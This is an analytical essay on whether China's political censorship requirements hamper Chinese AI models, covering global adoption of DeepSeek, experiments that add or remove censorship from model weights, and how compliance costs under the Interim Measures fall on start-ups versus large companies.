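ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and other companies have built models that compete worldwide, disproving predictions that censorship would handicap every Chinese model. It says observers made those predictions soon after Baidu presented Ernie Bot with pre-recorded demonstrations in March 2023.

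The SCMP opinion piece *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown* gave reasons to doubt that censorship would hold back Chinese AI: many models are built for industry, AI is important to Beijing, and Chinese companies are ingenious. Helping a factory schedule repairs, for example, rarely involves discussing politics.

Many foreign developers also seem to care more about price and flexibility. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that users liked DeepSeek's R1 and V3 because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for many jobs. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Chinese newspaper's figure that Chinese models accounted for over half of global token use in February 2026. However, the article IANS summarises reports that most large companies contract directly with American providers or use American cloud platforms, where Chinese models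 are much less common. The token figure may therefore miss much of that business.

These successes show that censorship did not prevent Chinese companies from building capable or popular models, but the companies might have done better without it. It is also hard to blame censorship for any remaining gap with American models, since American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

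Experiments that alter model weights come closest to isolating how censorship affects performance. Reasoning scores changed little when Naseh and colleagues added censorship to a small Qwen model, or when Perplexity removed it from R1. Political training may therefore reduce general ability only slightly, although the tests of insecure code suggest possible side effects.

None of these experiments measured staffing, delays or lost customers, and no study discussed here isolates the full cost. Researchers could measure part of it by comparing when a company releases a model abroad with when it offers the same model to the Chinese public.

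### Who bears the cost

Regulators have tried to make the rules easier on developers. They softened the final text of the Interim Measures and exempted research and internal use, which lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun said greatly reduced the compliance burden of developing models. The safety standard also caps needless refusals, which preserves some of a chatbot's usefulness.

The CAC promised "inclusive and prudent" supervision, with different rules for different types and levels of risk. It also promised to promote shared computing power and public training data, which would probably help small companies most. Yet Zou and Zhang find that the Interim Measures give the same duties to the developer of a large model and a company that builds an app on it, and they want developers of the underlying models to have more room to experiment.

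Several places in China are also testing "sandboxes", where companies can try new products on a limited scale and correct mistakes without the usual consequences. A commentary by Jin Guanping recommends easier terms for mature technologies with little risk of wider harm, and stricter ones for areas such as finance and data security. A general chatbot that discusses politics seems unlikely to qualify for the easier terms.

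Some Chinese scholars want regulators to ease the rules further. Zou and Zhang cite the law professor Wang Liming, who thinks the greatest danger for China is falling behind in technology. A June 2026 essay in *Twenty-First Century*, a Hong Kong journal, warns against letting "risk anxiety" drive lawmakers towards early, strict and comprehensive regulation. Such arguments about technology and development are probably safer to make in China than a claim that people have a right to criticise the Party.

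The cost is almost certainly harder to bear for a start-up that trains its own model than for a large company. The standard suggests the same minimum number of keywords and test questions for both. If the whole filing process cost one million yuan, that would be 10% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns 10 million yuan, but 0.001% for a company that earns 100 billion. Large internet companies also had moderation teams and keyword lists before they built chatbots, and some helped draft the standard.

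A start-up can avoid much of this work by building on a filed model and using the simpler registration process, but it then depends on another company's technology and political training. Large companies do need more monitoring staff because they have more users, and the CAC has singled out the best-known chatbots in its campaigns.
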